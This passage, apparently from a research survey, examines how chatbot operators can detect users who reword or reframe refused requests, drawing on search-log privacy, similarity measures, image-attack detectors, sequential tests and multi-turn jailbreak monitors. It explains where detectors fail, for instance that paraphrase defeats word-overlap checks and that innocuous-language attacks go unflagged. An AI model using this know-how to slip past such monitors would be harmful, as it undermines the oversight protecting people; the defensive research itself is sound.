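The AOL log that Huang and Efthimiadis studied is also the best-known example of what can go wrong when a company publishes search logs. In August 2006 AOL released three months of searches by more than 657,000 users, replacing each username with a number. A spokesperson told eWeek (*AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill*) that AOL had meant to offer academics new research tools and that nobody had vetted the release properly.

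Within days, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) of the New York Times had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in the town of Lilburn, homes sold in a particular subdivision, several people with the surname Arnold, "numb fingers" and "60 single men". Thousands of people could have typed any one of these searches, but the number AOL had assigned to protect her linked them, and together they identified her.

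A detector relies on the same effect. Colin's requests reveal little unless they are read as a series, which is possible only because something links them to him. If AOL had shuffled the searches and removed the user numbers, Barbaro and Zeller would have had a far harder job. Huang and Efthimiadis couldn't have done their study, because they needed to know each user's previous search. Shuffling still wouldn't have protected everyone. World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* reports that some people had typed their own names, addresses or Social Security numbers into the search box.

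Geist (2006) concluded in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* that search companies shouldn't keep such data for any significant time. AOL's mistake was publishing the log, which a company running a monitor has no reason to do, so the case is a stronger argument against releasing linked histories than against holding them. But Geist also worried about hackers and about police searching the records for suspects, and those risks apply to any history a company stores.

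Chat histories can be at least as revealing as searches. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* notes that conversations with chatbots often contain private or identifying details. TeachPrivacy's *AOL Search Privacy Case* points out that AOL published its log without users' consent, whereas WildChat's users had consented. Even so, the story researchers recognised that linking chats across addresses went further. They paraphrased their examples and did not try to identify anyone. They also planned to release identifiers without the text, so that a chat WildChat had deleted at a user's request would disappear from their data too.

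A company could store less, but what it keeps also matters. Brown and colleagues' monitor holds at most 30 of a user's prompts, the ones a filter rated most alarming. Many of an honest person's would probably concern illness, sex, violence or despair, and a leak would expose them without the ordinary messages that explained them. Keeping only the times of messages would be far safer, but the company could not see what anyone was asking for.

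The company can also delete messages sooner. Colin made all his attempts within ten minutes, so an hour of history would be enough to connect them, even across several chats. A task that someone splits up over a month would need a month of history. One compromise is to keep an hour of history for everyone and a longer record only for accounts where the chatbot has refused something seriously dangerous. Since refusals are rare, most people's messages would be deleted after an hour. However, the early steps of a split-up task would also be deleted if the chatbot had answered every request so far.

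## Similarity: following a request through changes of wording

Even if a company has collected all of Colin's messages in one history, a detector still has to identify the story, the job and the translation as attempts to get the method the chatbot refused to give. It can measure *lexical similarity*, which is how many words or word sequences two requests share, or *semantic similarity*, which is how close they are in meaning. Programs usually measure semantic similarity by comparing embeddings. Four other signals depend less on the text itself.

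| Signal | What the detector checks | Honest behaviour that looks the same | What rewording does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | how much text the two requests have in common | resending a long prompt with small edits | lowers it quickly, to zero for a full paraphrase |
| Closeness of embeddings | how near the two requests are in meaning | asking about another side of the same subject | lowers it less, unless the setting changes too |
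| Sameness of goal | whether a full answer to the new request would also satisfy the refused one | correcting a misunderstanding and asking again | nothing, if the detector judges the goal correctly |
| What changed | whether the user altered the framing or the content sought | adding a true reason | appears as a change of framing |
| Number and timing of retries | how many attempts followed a refusal, and how soon | being stuck | nothing directly, but a missed link restarts the count |
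| What the answers disclosed | how much of the refused content the user has now received | learning the same facts for another purpose | nothing, because the signal depends on the answers |

### Counting shared words

A common measure of lexical similarity is *Jaccard overlap*, the number of distinct items two texts share divided by the total number of distinct items across both. The items are often three-word sequences, which keep some of the word order.

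The question "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt" has twelve words and contains ten three-word sequences, from "how do I" to "white cotton shirt". The table compares it with two other questions.

| Second question | Sequences in it | Shared with the first | Different sequences in the pair | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a white wool carpet | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
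| What removes a Merlot stain from a pale cotton top | 8 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The carpet question needs a different answer, since a carpet won't fit in a washing machine, but it scores 0.67. The Merlot question is a paraphrase of the first question and scores zero. A detector that relied on this measure would get both pairs wrong.

Overlap also falls when a user adds text. If a nine-word request reappears word for word inside a 40-word one, the longer request contains all seven of its three-word sequences but has 38 in total, so the overlap is 7/38, or 0.18. A detector can correct for this by dividing by the number of sequences in the shorter request instead, which gives 1, but this doesn't help with a paraphrase.

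Corll's scoring rule includes a check of this kind, called resampling detection. The program converts each user message to lower case, removes the punctuation and compares it with the user's previous message. It skips messages of fewer than 20 tokens, because short replies such as "yes, go on" would cause false alarms. If three or more consecutive pairs have an overlap above 0.5, it adds 0.7 to the conversation's risk score. The system blocks at 0.7 by default, so four similar messages in a row are enough to trigger a block even if nothing in them looks dangerous.

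Corll gives repetition so much weight because of an earlier finding that jailbreaks over several turns work about as well as retrying a single-turn one, with the chance of success rising towards a ceiling as attempts add up. The check suits near-verbatim retries. If a user changes one word in the middle of a 20-word message, the two versions share 15 of 21 sequences, an overlap of 0.71, which still counts as repetition. Corll acknowledges that rephrasing can defeat the rule's word patterns, and it can defeat this check too.

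The 20-token minimum also has a drawback, because the check skips shorter messages. It would miss the empty messages that the persistent GPT-3.5 Turbo users in Kireyev's study sent to get another answer, and it could miss many of Colin's requests. But it would flag an honest user who pastes in the same cover letter four times, asking for a different improvement each time.

Corll's overall results provide little evidence of how well the resampling check works, because only the nine handwritten attacks in the test included resampling. The results on harmless conversations are more informative, because Corll traces the false alarms to suspicious-sounding phrases in role-play, fiction and talk about AI, which suggests that the resampling check rarely misfired.

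### Closeness in meaning

An embedding model would probably place the Merlot question close to the original. Programs usually compare two embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

Much of the evidence on how far to trust this number comes from *semantic caches*, which save money by storing a chatbot's answers and reusing one when a new request is similar enough to an old one. A wrong match gives the user a wrong answer, so the people who build caches have good reason to check how often requests that score as similar need different answers.

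Requests with high similarity scores fairly often need different answers. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested a cache on pairs of questions from the website Quora. At a cosine threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches would have returned an answer that didn't fit the question. *InstCache* (2024) ran a cache on the English prompts in WildChat, where 22% matched another prompt at a threshold of 0.9 and almost 18% at 0.95. A language model checked the matched pairs and found that even these high scores didn't reliably mean that two users wanted the same thing.

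*KGCache* (2026) studied caches that store background facts for answering questions. On one of its two question sets, at every similarity threshold that produced a match, the stored facts differed in part from those the new question needed. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't necessarily prevent these mismatches. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily.

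Thresholds also depend on the embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compared two widely used models, MiniLM and gte-base. With MiniLM, a request and its nearest neighbour among 100,000 others typically had a cosine similarity of 0.55. Two random requests scored higher than that on average with gte-base, so a threshold of 0.55 would have matched nearly every pair. The equivalent threshold for gte-base was 0.85. A company that switches embedding models without recalibrating its threshold could end up linking almost all of its users' requests.

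Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similarity Is Not Validity* why no threshold can fix this. Similarity compares two requests, whereas *validity* depends on whether the stored answer fully satisfies the new request. If two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the cache has stored "the Matterhorn", the requests match perfectly but the answer is wrong. Adding a condition to a request can also change the answer a person needs while barely changing the embedding. If a request that the stored answer doesn't satisfy scores higher than one that it does, any threshold low enough to accept the second also accepts the first.

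A cleverer way of comparing embeddings can't recover what they have lost. Let *V* be whether the answer is valid, *T* the full text and *E* the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues write the information that the embeddings carry about validity as

*I*(*V*; *E*) = *I*(*V*; *T*) − *I*(*V*; *T* | *E*)

The last term is the information about validity that the text adds once the embeddings are known. If it is above zero, a program that uses only embeddings has less information about validity than one that reads the text. The lost details may be the important ones for a detector of probing. For example, a user can state in a word or two whether the locked car is theirs, and those words may barely change the embedding.

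Embeddings still have an advantage over word counts when someone rewords a request, and a model's internal representations show a similar pattern. Brown and colleagues plotted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as it processed different prompts. Jailbreak prompts fell near the refused questions they came from. When a task was split into pieces, the pieces mostly fell near harmless questions, and they looked more harmless as their number grew. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two and gives no detection rate, but it suggests that the model's internal representation of a disguised request keeps much of the original meaning.

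### The same goal in a new frame

The idea of validity suggests a better test for probing than similarity. A detector can check whether a full answer to the new request would also satisfy the refused one. The result can depend on which request was refused. A complete course in locksmithing would tell Colin how to open the car, but instructions for one car wouldn't satisfy someone who had asked for the course.

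*DARWIN* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that judges whether a disguised request has kept its original goal. The judge compares the action requested, the intended outcome and any essential targets or conditions. A change of wording, language or fictional setting doesn't count as a new goal, but a switch to prevention, criticism or general discussion does. The instructions also forbid the judge to use the original request to supply an intention missing from the disguised one. This rule protects honest users, because a judge that has just read a refused request may read the same intention into the next one.

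Some cases are hard to judge however the test is worded. Ruth asks what a roadside service would do. A full answer could say only that someone will come, check that the car is hers, open it and charge her a fee, or it could also describe how they open it. Colin's story has the opposite problem, since a good scene may need only a character who gets the door open. The result depends on how much detail the judge expects in a "full" answer, so two careful judges could disagree.

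Once the detector has decided that the goal is the same, it can check what did change. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, treat every prompt as a combination of a *goal* and a *framing*, the way the user presents the goal. In their theory, doing a task has a reward *r* and a penalty *b*, which depend only on the goal. The framing *F* sets the weights *w*(*F*) that the model gives to these considerations, and the model complies if

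*w*(*F*) · (*r* − *b*) > *U*

where *U* is a threshold learned in training. A new framing can therefore turn a refusal into an answer with the goal unchanged. This describes how the model behaves and doesn't establish that it performs any such calculation.

Farzam and colleagues also built a tool that separates a prompt's goal from its framing. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same goal and different framings, and pairs with the same framing and different goals. They then trained a small network to split a language model's internal activity into one part for the goal and one for the framing. A detector that looks for unusual framings improved on existing methods across several families of models. However, it judges each prompt separately, which limits its use for detecting repeated attempts. A framing can also be unusual for good reasons, such as when a novelist writes the prompt.

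In a session, a detector could use the same separation to compare requests:

| | Same framing | New framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Same goal** | a plain retry | a rewording, a clarification or probing |
| **New goal** | a user working through a list | a new topic |

The top right cell contains both Colin and anyone who repeats an honest request with more explanation. The table can therefore rule out many harmless sessions, but it can't identify the harmful ones. A program also can't separate goals from framings perfectly. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap between the two parts, because not every goal can be combined with every framing in a natural prompt.

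Zhang and colleagues designed another method of finding a framing, in their case to protect caches. In the attacks they study, the attacker plants a bad answer under a request that combines a reworded ordinary question with extra text. The defence deletes parts of the stored request and checks whether the remaining text is closer to a new user's question than the full request was. They call the largest increase in cosine similarity the *deletion gain*. Harmless instructions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a gain, so a second check tests whether the deleted text affected the answer. At a false positive rate of 5%, the two checks blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of the planted entries, depending on the type of attack.

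A detector of probing could delete parts of Colin's second message and compare the remainder with his first. Removing the story would probably make the two more similar, which would suggest that the second message was the first with a story added. That study did not test this use. Similarity would also rise for an honest user who repeated a request and added the reason for it, so a rise is evidence that the goal stayed the same but does not show whether the reason is true.

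An alternative to detecting new framings is to make them less useful. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to refuse a disguised request whenever it would refuse the plain one. Even if this worked perfectly, a company would still need to distinguish a disguise from a clarification that should change the answer.

### Retries and what the answers gave away

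When a user rewords a request, the detector may not recognise it as another attempt, so its count of attempts is only as reliable as its measure of similarity. Timing, already a weak signal in chat, depends on that measure too.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) sorts 48,339 jailbreak conversations into eight strategies, one of which is to keep presenting a refused request from new angles until the model complies. But a conversation counts as a jailbreak only if the model produced something harmful. If a user tried ten framings and got ten refusals, the conversation would be labelled safe, so a detector trained on these labels could learn to recognise successful attempts better than persistent ones.

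A company can also look for evidence in the answers it has released. Sun and colleagues describe a ledger that records what each released answer contributes to a harmful task. The task is complete once the ledger contains every piece the task needs. Disguising the requests doesn't help a user as long as the company can tell what each answer supplied.

Refusals add nothing to the ledger, so it stays empty while a probing user keeps failing. It becomes useful once the chatbot reveals something, for example if Colin's scene named a tool and his next message asked how the character used it. *THRD* (2026) applies this idea by judging each answer after the chatbot has sent it and using the result on the next turn. One partly helpful answer is rarely a serious failure, but it can show where a conversation is heading. TurnGate, a monitor described in *Cognitive Firewall*, reads each answer together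 with the conversation before the chatbot sends it, and blocks at the first turn that would enable harm.

Harmless users can collect the same pieces of a harmful task as an attacker. For 91 harmful tasks made up of 365 pieces, Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless requests that would have supplied the same pieces. They tested ten monitors in a setting where the company couldn't reliably tell which requests came from one person. Every monitor, including one given an exact list of what each request would supply, either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. A monitor that knows what each answer discloses therefore also needs to know who is collecting the answers.

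### Near-identical images

Researchers first developed stateful detection for image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, perhaps calling a screw a dog. An attacker who can't inspect the classifier can still find one by sending it thousands of slightly different images and learning from the labels. The series looks unusual even if each image looks ordinary.

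Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed monitoring the series. Their detector keeps each user's past images and works as follows:

1. A neural network converts every image into 256 numbers, having learned to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated or brightened copy of it.
2. For each new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances.
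3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the user, and the company can close the account.

They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. Both attacks they tried eventually succeeded, but one set off 6,377 detections on average and the other 288. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 images, which is the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier images and clears its history after each detection. An attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

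*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made detection much faster with a method already used to find plagiarised code and spam. The system rounds an image's pixel values, puts them in a row and turns every short run of pixels into a hash. It keeps 50 hashes as the image's fingerprint and counts how many match an earlier fingerprint. This is close to counting the three-word sequences that two texts share, with pixels in place of words.

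Blacklight usually detected an attack after two to six images, though one type of attack took just under 40 on average. It compares images from all users, so an attacker can't avoid comparison with earlier images by opening a new account. It rejects a suspicious image but leaves the account open, so a false alarm does less harm to an honest user.

The attacker's final image has to look almost the same as the original, so many of the images along the way must resemble one another. Both detectors take advantage of this resemblance. In three attacks that the Blacklight team examined, consecutive images were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of harmless images.

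Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out what limits such detectors. Suppose a detector flags any image within a distance *t* of an earlier one, and let *M* be the average distance between two harmless images. By a standard inequality, at most a share *M*/*t* of harmless pairs can be further apart than *t*. If the false positive rate is *f*, that share has to be 1 − *f*, so *t* can be no larger than *M*/(1 − *f*). The detector can only catch changes smaller than *t*. In the simplest case, where the detector's measurements preserve distances exactly, this gives

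detection rate ≤ the chance that the attacker's change is no larger than *M*/(1 − *f*)

Detection therefore gets harder when attackers spread their images out and easier when harmless images differ more from one another. A real detector usually needs a far smaller *t* than this limit allows to keep false alarms rare. In experiments with up to a million images, catching more attack images meant flagging more harmless ones, whatever the threshold, and larger changes by the attacker made this trade-off worse.

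Adaptive attacks then weakened the detectors that compare images in pairs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a system that analyses the structure of the whole series. It links each new image to the most similar earlier ones, much as the story researchers linked prompts into edit trees. An attack produces an orderly tree because the attacker tries many small changes to one image, moves to a slightly altered version and repeats the process. Harmless images form loose, irregular groups. The system had a false positive rate of 0.04%, and an adaptive attack succeeded against it 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% and 87.72% against two detectors that compare pairs.

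Some harmless series are as repetitive as an attack. A security camera, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical images. To distinguish the two, the system in Lee, Fang and Chang's *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds a run of similar images, then tests whether the classifier's confidence follows a trend over time. An attacker produces a trend by using earlier results to choose each image, while the camera's images don't depend on those results.

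On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the second check helped lower the average false positive rate to 0.06, from 0.42 for Blacklight with its usual settings. Camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 harmless images in each test, so the gap would be smaller for a service that rarely receives such images. Adjusting Blacklight's settings removed its false positives, but it then caught only 54% of the attack images, while the new system caught nearly all.

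### From images to language

Like these detectors, a chatbot can keep a history, compare each request with earlier ones and examine the pattern they form. But the image detectors worked because an attacker has to stay close to the original picture, whereas a chatbot user only has to keep the goal, which can be worded in countless ways. The Merlot question shares no three-word sequence with the shirt question, much like the semantic rephrasings that the AOL rules missed.

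Hooda and colleagues' formula applies to images, but by analogy, both quantities in their limit also look worse for text. People who reword a request can move a long way from the original, and harmless requests are often close together. In the *InstCache* test, more than a fifth of the prompts had a near neighbour at 0.9. A threshold loose enough to catch rewordings would therefore link many requests from unrelated users.

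Lee and colleagues' second check is also much less useful in a chat. It doesn't flag the camera, because what the camera sends doesn't depend on the classifier's output, but nearly everyone in a chat responds to the last reply. Ruth mentions her keys because the chatbot refused her, so a detector can't distinguish her from Colin just by checking whether a message depends on the refusal before it. It would have to look at how the user responded.

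*TwinGate* (2026) is a stateful detector for language that learns to recognise requests serving the same intent, even when they come from different accounts. At the same false positive rate, it caught considerably more attacks than Llama-Guard-3-8B, which classifies each message on its own. A simpler monitor that reads a window of recent messages flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic. Each attack split a task into requests for different things, so the results support looking for a shared intent but don't show how well this works when one request is reworded several times.

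The ranking of the six signals therefore rests partly on measurement and partly on reasoning. In search logs, edit distance linked related queries better than timing did, and Hassan's heads and modifiers, which come closer to a searcher's goal, did better than plain word overlap. Those searchers weren't hiding anything, but with image attackers who were, the shape of the whole series held up better than comparisons between pairs. For chatbot users who deliberately reword a refused request, the ranking rests on reasoning. Sameness of goal should hold up best, followed by embeddings and then shared words. What the answers disclosed should also hold up well, but only after the chatbot has disclosed something. The number of retries has no fixed place in this order, because counting them depends on whichever signal links the messages.

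### The locked car under each signal

As with the search rules, word overlap could easily link Ruth's messages more closely than Colin's. Embeddings would probably link Colin's messages better, but they would also link Ruth's, because both of hers are about getting into a locked car.

The goal does separate them. If the chatbot fully answered any of Colin's later requests, he would have the method he first asked for. Ruth could get a complete answer to her question and still not know how to open the door. Word overlap depends on how much wording each user happened to keep from one message to the next, and Colin kept very little. But he can't change his goal without giving up the method he wanted.

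Colin's changing reasons add to this evidence, because he gives each new one just after the last one failed. If he had given only one, he would look like anyone who had explained a request and asked again.

If Ruth does have to ask for the method, her goal becomes as constant as Colin's, and a detector that counted changes of framing might count hers too. But her reasons build on one another and can all be true at once. The keys are on the seat, nobody will come out, and it is getting dark. Colin drops each reason when he gives the next. A language model could check whether a user's explanations fit together, although a locksmith who writes fiction might fail that check and a thief with a consistent story would pass it.

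Answering part of the request could also help show what Colin wants. The chatbot might write a scene in which the character gets the car open and drives away, without explaining how. That might satisfy a novelist. If Colin replies that the scene is fine but he needs the method spelled out, this suggests he wants the method more than the story, though some novelists do care a great deal about such details.

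## Accumulated evidence: from single turns to a verdict on the session

A company has to combine the evidence from Colin's messages into one decision about the session. The method matters as much as the choice of signals, because some common methods discard the fact that he kept trying.

### Why averaging fails

Averaging the risk scores of individual messages doesn't account for how many times a user has tried. Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and the company blocks a session when its average reaches 0.7. A session with twenty messages at 0.5 has the same average as a session with one, so neither is blocked.

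Giving later messages more weight doesn't help. If every message has the same score *s* and message *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, the weighted average is

(*w*₁*s* + *w*₂*s* + … + *w*ₙ*s*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) = *s*

Corll argues that averages are unsuitable for detecting persistence because an average can never exceed the highest score in it. If no message in a session reaches 0.7, the session's average can't either. When Corll tried a weighted average on the nine handwritten attacks, five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in those five matched a suspicious pattern.

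Simply adding the scores has the opposite fault. If harmless messages score 0.02 each, the 35th one takes the total to 0.7, and the company blocks the user only because the conversation was long. A usable rule has to respond to repeated suspicious messages without penalising long conversations.

### Peak and accumulation

Corll's rule starts from the worst message and adds to it. It is meant for programs that pass requests between an app and a chatbot and have no time to consult another language model, so it relies on matching phrases. Each category of phrase has a weight, such as 0.5 for attempts to change the model's role and 0.3 for claims that someone in authority has given permission. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The score for the session is

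score = peak + 0.45 × share + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest message score, the share is the proportion of messages that match anything, and the last term counts the different categories in the session. The system adds 0.2 if the scores have risen over at least the last three messages, and 0.7 for the near-verbatim repetition described earlier. The total can't exceed 1, and the system blocks at 0.7.

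In one of Corll's examples, four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two suspicious ones belong to different categories. The session score starts at the peak, 0.5, then gains 0.225 because half the messages match and 0.15 for the second category. The total is 0.875, so the system blocks the session, whereas a plain average would be 0.2. Four messages at 0.5 in a single category together score 0.95. A session with one message at 0.3 and three harmless ones scores 0.41, and the system lets it through.

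The rule accumulates less than its name suggests, because the score measures how much of a conversation looks suspicious, not the number of attempts. The share is 1 whether two messages out of two match or twenty out of twenty, so someone who tries twenty times at 0.5 scores the same 0.95 as someone who tries twice.

The rule's 90.8% recall in Corll's main test, at a 1.2% false positive rate, partly reflects how Corll assembled the attacks. Of the 579 artificial conversations, 179 repeat one category, 300 mix several, and 100 start harmlessly and escalate, all of which are patterns that raise the rule's score.

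One of Corll's own checks shows how artificial the attacks are. Raising the persistence factor, the 0.45 in the formula, from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%. A conversation in which every message matches a single category of weight 0.3 scores 0.675 with the lower factor and exactly 0.700 with the higher one, so a group of identical attacks crossed the threshold together. Real users' attempts are unlikely to score so uniformly.

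The rule's 0% recall on attacks in innocuous language, including a collection built on gradual escalation, suggests that it would miss Colin too. His score could still be zero after four attempts. The rule scans the user's messages but not the refusals, which are the most informative part of his session.

### Wald's test and the port scanners

A retry after a refusal is evidence of probing even when the wording is innocent. To combine several retries, a detector needs to know how much more common each one is among users who are probing than among honest users. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for combining evidence this way, to inspect factory goods. An inspector who tests items one at a time can stop as soon as the results are clear enough, which usually takes fewer items than testing a sample of fixed size.

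Applied to users, Wald's *sequential test* keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. After each event, the detector multiplies the ratio by

chance of the event if the user is probing / chance of the event if the user is honest

It flags the user if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, clears the user if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for more evidence. The company chooses the recall and the false positive rate it wants, and these determine the thresholds:

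upper = recall / false positive rate

lower = (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

The upper threshold limits the share of honest users the test flags. If it is 90, a probing user is at least 90 times as likely as an honest one to produce any given series of events that reaches it. The same ratio holds for all such series combined, so the test flags probing users at a rate at least 90 times that for honest ones. Since it can flag at most 100% of probing users, it can flag at most 1/90, or about 1.1%, of honest ones.

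Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, applied this method to port scans, which closely resemble repeated attempts to get refused content. Before breaking into a network, attackers often run a *port scan*, in which they contact many of its addresses to find a vulnerable server. They don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connections fail, while ordinary visitors mostly go to servers that exist. A failed connection, like a refusal, is an outcome the defender can record without interpreting anything the visitor sent.

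Jung and colleagues used day-long connection logs from two research laboratories. They first counted the machines each visitor had failed to reach, but this count didn't separate known attackers from other visitors, partly because scanners work at very different speeds. The share of failures worked much better, because most other visitors had either no failures or only failures.

They assumed that an honest visitor's connections succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20% of the time. Each failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each success divides it by 4. They aimed for 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which puts the upper threshold at 99. Three straight failures bring the ratio to 64 and a fourth brings it to 256, so it takes at least four failures to flag a scanner.

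The laboratories' existing system flagged a visitor only after it had tried 20 addresses. The new test caught all 129 scanners that the old system found, and needed at most six attempts. At the larger laboratory, it also cleared 2,343 of 2,811 apparently honest visitors, wrongly flagged 33 (1.2%) and reached no verdict on 435. These figures slightly overstate the test's accuracy, because Jung and colleagues relied partly on the share of failed connections to decide who was honest, and they describe their own argument as nearly circular.

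The 33 false alarms have counterparts in chat. All but four came from web crawlers, which visit many pages to index them, and from proxies, which pass on the traffic of many people. A shared chat account would cause the same problem as a proxy. Three others came from machines answering connections the laboratory had started, and Jung and colleagues suggest keeping a list of such "friendly" machines. Likewise, if a chatbot refuses a request and asks what the user needs it for, the detector shouldn't count the reply as persistence, because the chatbot asked for it.

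Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, note that judging visitors by whether their connections succeed remains hard to evade, but that machines and services on many networks now come and go. An honest visitor may fail to connect because a service has stopped. Mistaken refusals cause the same problem for a chatbot. If an update made the model more cautious, it would refuse more requests from honest users, and evidence would build up against them without any change in their behaviour.

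Jung and colleagues counted only a visitor's first attempt to reach each machine and ignored any repeats, whereas Colin keeps trying to get the same content. The closest chat equivalent of a port scan would be a user who asks for one forbidden thing after another. The study's results therefore give little indication of how much evidence repeated attempts at the same goal provide.

### Counting retries after refusals

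The rates in this example are made up, because nobody knows how often probing and honest users retry. Suppose probing users retry the same goal after 80% of refusals and honest users after 40%. A retry then doubles the odds that the user is probing. Accepting the refusal cuts those odds to a third of what they were, because probing users accept 20% of refusals and honest users accept 60%.

Suppose the company will tolerate a 1% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate. The upper threshold is then 0.90/0.01, or 90, and the lower one is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. The ratio reaches 64 after six straight retries and 128 after seven, so the detector flags the user after the seventh. The odds that the user is probing also depend on the base rate. A ratio of 90 means odds of 90 to 1 only if probing and honest users are equally common.

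An event that better distinguishes probing users from honest ones would speed this up. The last column of the table assumes an event that follows 80% of refusals to probing users but only 20% of refusals to honest users.

| | 80% against 40% | 80% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The event multiplies the ratio by | 2 | 4 |
| Its absence multiplies the ratio by | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Events in a row needed to flag a user | 7 | 4 |
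| Absences in a row needed to clear a user | 3 | 2 |
| Average refusals before a verdict on a probing user | about 13 | about 6 |

Retrying a request without the reason given last time might be such an event, since Colin does it and honest users presumably do it less. This is also a guess, and a company would have to measure the difference.

Colin has retried three times. His ratio is 8 if each retry doubles it and 64 if each one quadruples it. Both values are below the threshold, though at 64 one more retry would cross it. Ruth asked for something else after her refusal, which lowers her ratio to a third or a quarter, not low enough to clear her. The test would reach no verdict on either of them, which seems right given how little they have done.

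The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Only about 21% of probing users would make seven retries in a row (0.8 to the seventh power). To catch 90%, the detector has to follow users through a mixture of retries and accepted refusals, which takes 13 refusals on average. Few chat sessions contain that many. Most users in Kireyev's data wrote nothing more after the first refusal, and Colin stopped at four requests. A test based on ordinary retries would therefore have to track a user's whole account, and one of the attempts might well have worked before the test reached a verdict.

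### When one retry makes the next more likely

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the events are independent given the type of user. For example, an honest user's fifth retry would have to be no more likely than the first. Jung and colleagues make the same assumption about connections and note that it may fail. They expect failures to follow failures and successes to follow successes in practice, which brings the ratio to a threshold sooner than the evidence justifies.

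Retries almost certainly depend on one another, because people differ in how easily they give up. Suppose half of honest users retry after 70% of refusals and the other half after 10%. The average is still 40%, so a company that measured only the average would notice no difference. But if the chatbot kept refusing, 4.1% of honest users would retry seven times in a row, compared with 0.16% if they all retried at the average rate. Seven straight retries would then be only about 5 times as common among probing users as among honest ones, though the detector would still calculate a ratio of 128.

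The error arises because the first few retries already show that a user is stubborn. Later retries mostly confirm this, but the detector counts each one as new evidence of probing. This explanation fits the rising persistence that Odijk and colleagues found in search logs.

A shared cause behind several retries has the same effect. A model that misread Ruth's first explanation may well misread her second, giving her the same reason to try again. In an extreme case, a user who pressed a button seven times because the page had frozen would register seven retries, but together they would be only one piece of evidence, and it would not suggest bad intent.

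The correct calculation uses the probability of the whole series instead of multiplying by 2 each time. This requires the fraction of honest users who go on to a third attempt after retrying twice, and the same fraction for probing users. Jung and colleagues note that such dependence complicates the computation. In chat, the calculation also requires data on many refused users whose intentions are known. Without such data, a company can at least count identical resends as one event and limit how much any run of similar retries can add.

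Wald's test also assumes that a user is one kind of person from beginning to end. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a related method that factories use to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. It adds up the evidence but never lets the total fall below zero, so an hour of harmless conversation doesn't offset what comes after it. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a chat detector around it. The detector reads the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, turns it into a risk score *r* for each turn, and updates a total *G*:

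new *G* = max(0, old *G* + log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) − *κ*)

Here *κ* is the average value of the logarithm in harmless conversations, so an ordinary turn barely changes the total. The detector raises an alarm when *G* reaches a threshold. If *G* is close to the threshold, a second network simulates how the conversation might continue with a hostile user and with a harmless one. A large difference between the two simulations triggers the alarm early.

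On three collections of multi-turn attacks, Yan and colleagues' detector raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Eight other defences either gave at most about half a turn's warning or reacted too late. Yan and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0%, several times Corll's, but it was tested on harmless conversations about the same topics as the attacks, which are harder to tell apart from them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, however, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that a CUSUM monitor raised an alarm on only 12% of successful jailbreaks, because single turns often carried no evidence to accumulate.

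### Detectors that read the whole conversation

A company can have a model judge the whole conversation instead of combining scores with a formula. The table compares four detectors from earlier sections. The last column covers attacks that the detector's designers did not use as examples, so it is the best available indication of how the detector would handle new attacks.

| Source | How the detector works | Training data | False positives | New types of attack |
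|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues | a small language model reads the dialogue and writes a warning to the chatbot | 2,177 dialogues with a label for every turn | no figure | success fell from 88% to 18% for one type and from 100% to 90% for another |
| *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* | one network summarises each turn, a second compares the summaries | 98,626 conversations, half of them jailbreaks | 2.8% | no separate figures |
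| *THRD* | a language model judges the latest message, the history and the last answer | none | 12.4% and 18.8% on harmless prompts that look dangerous | success between 0.2% and 4.0% for two types |
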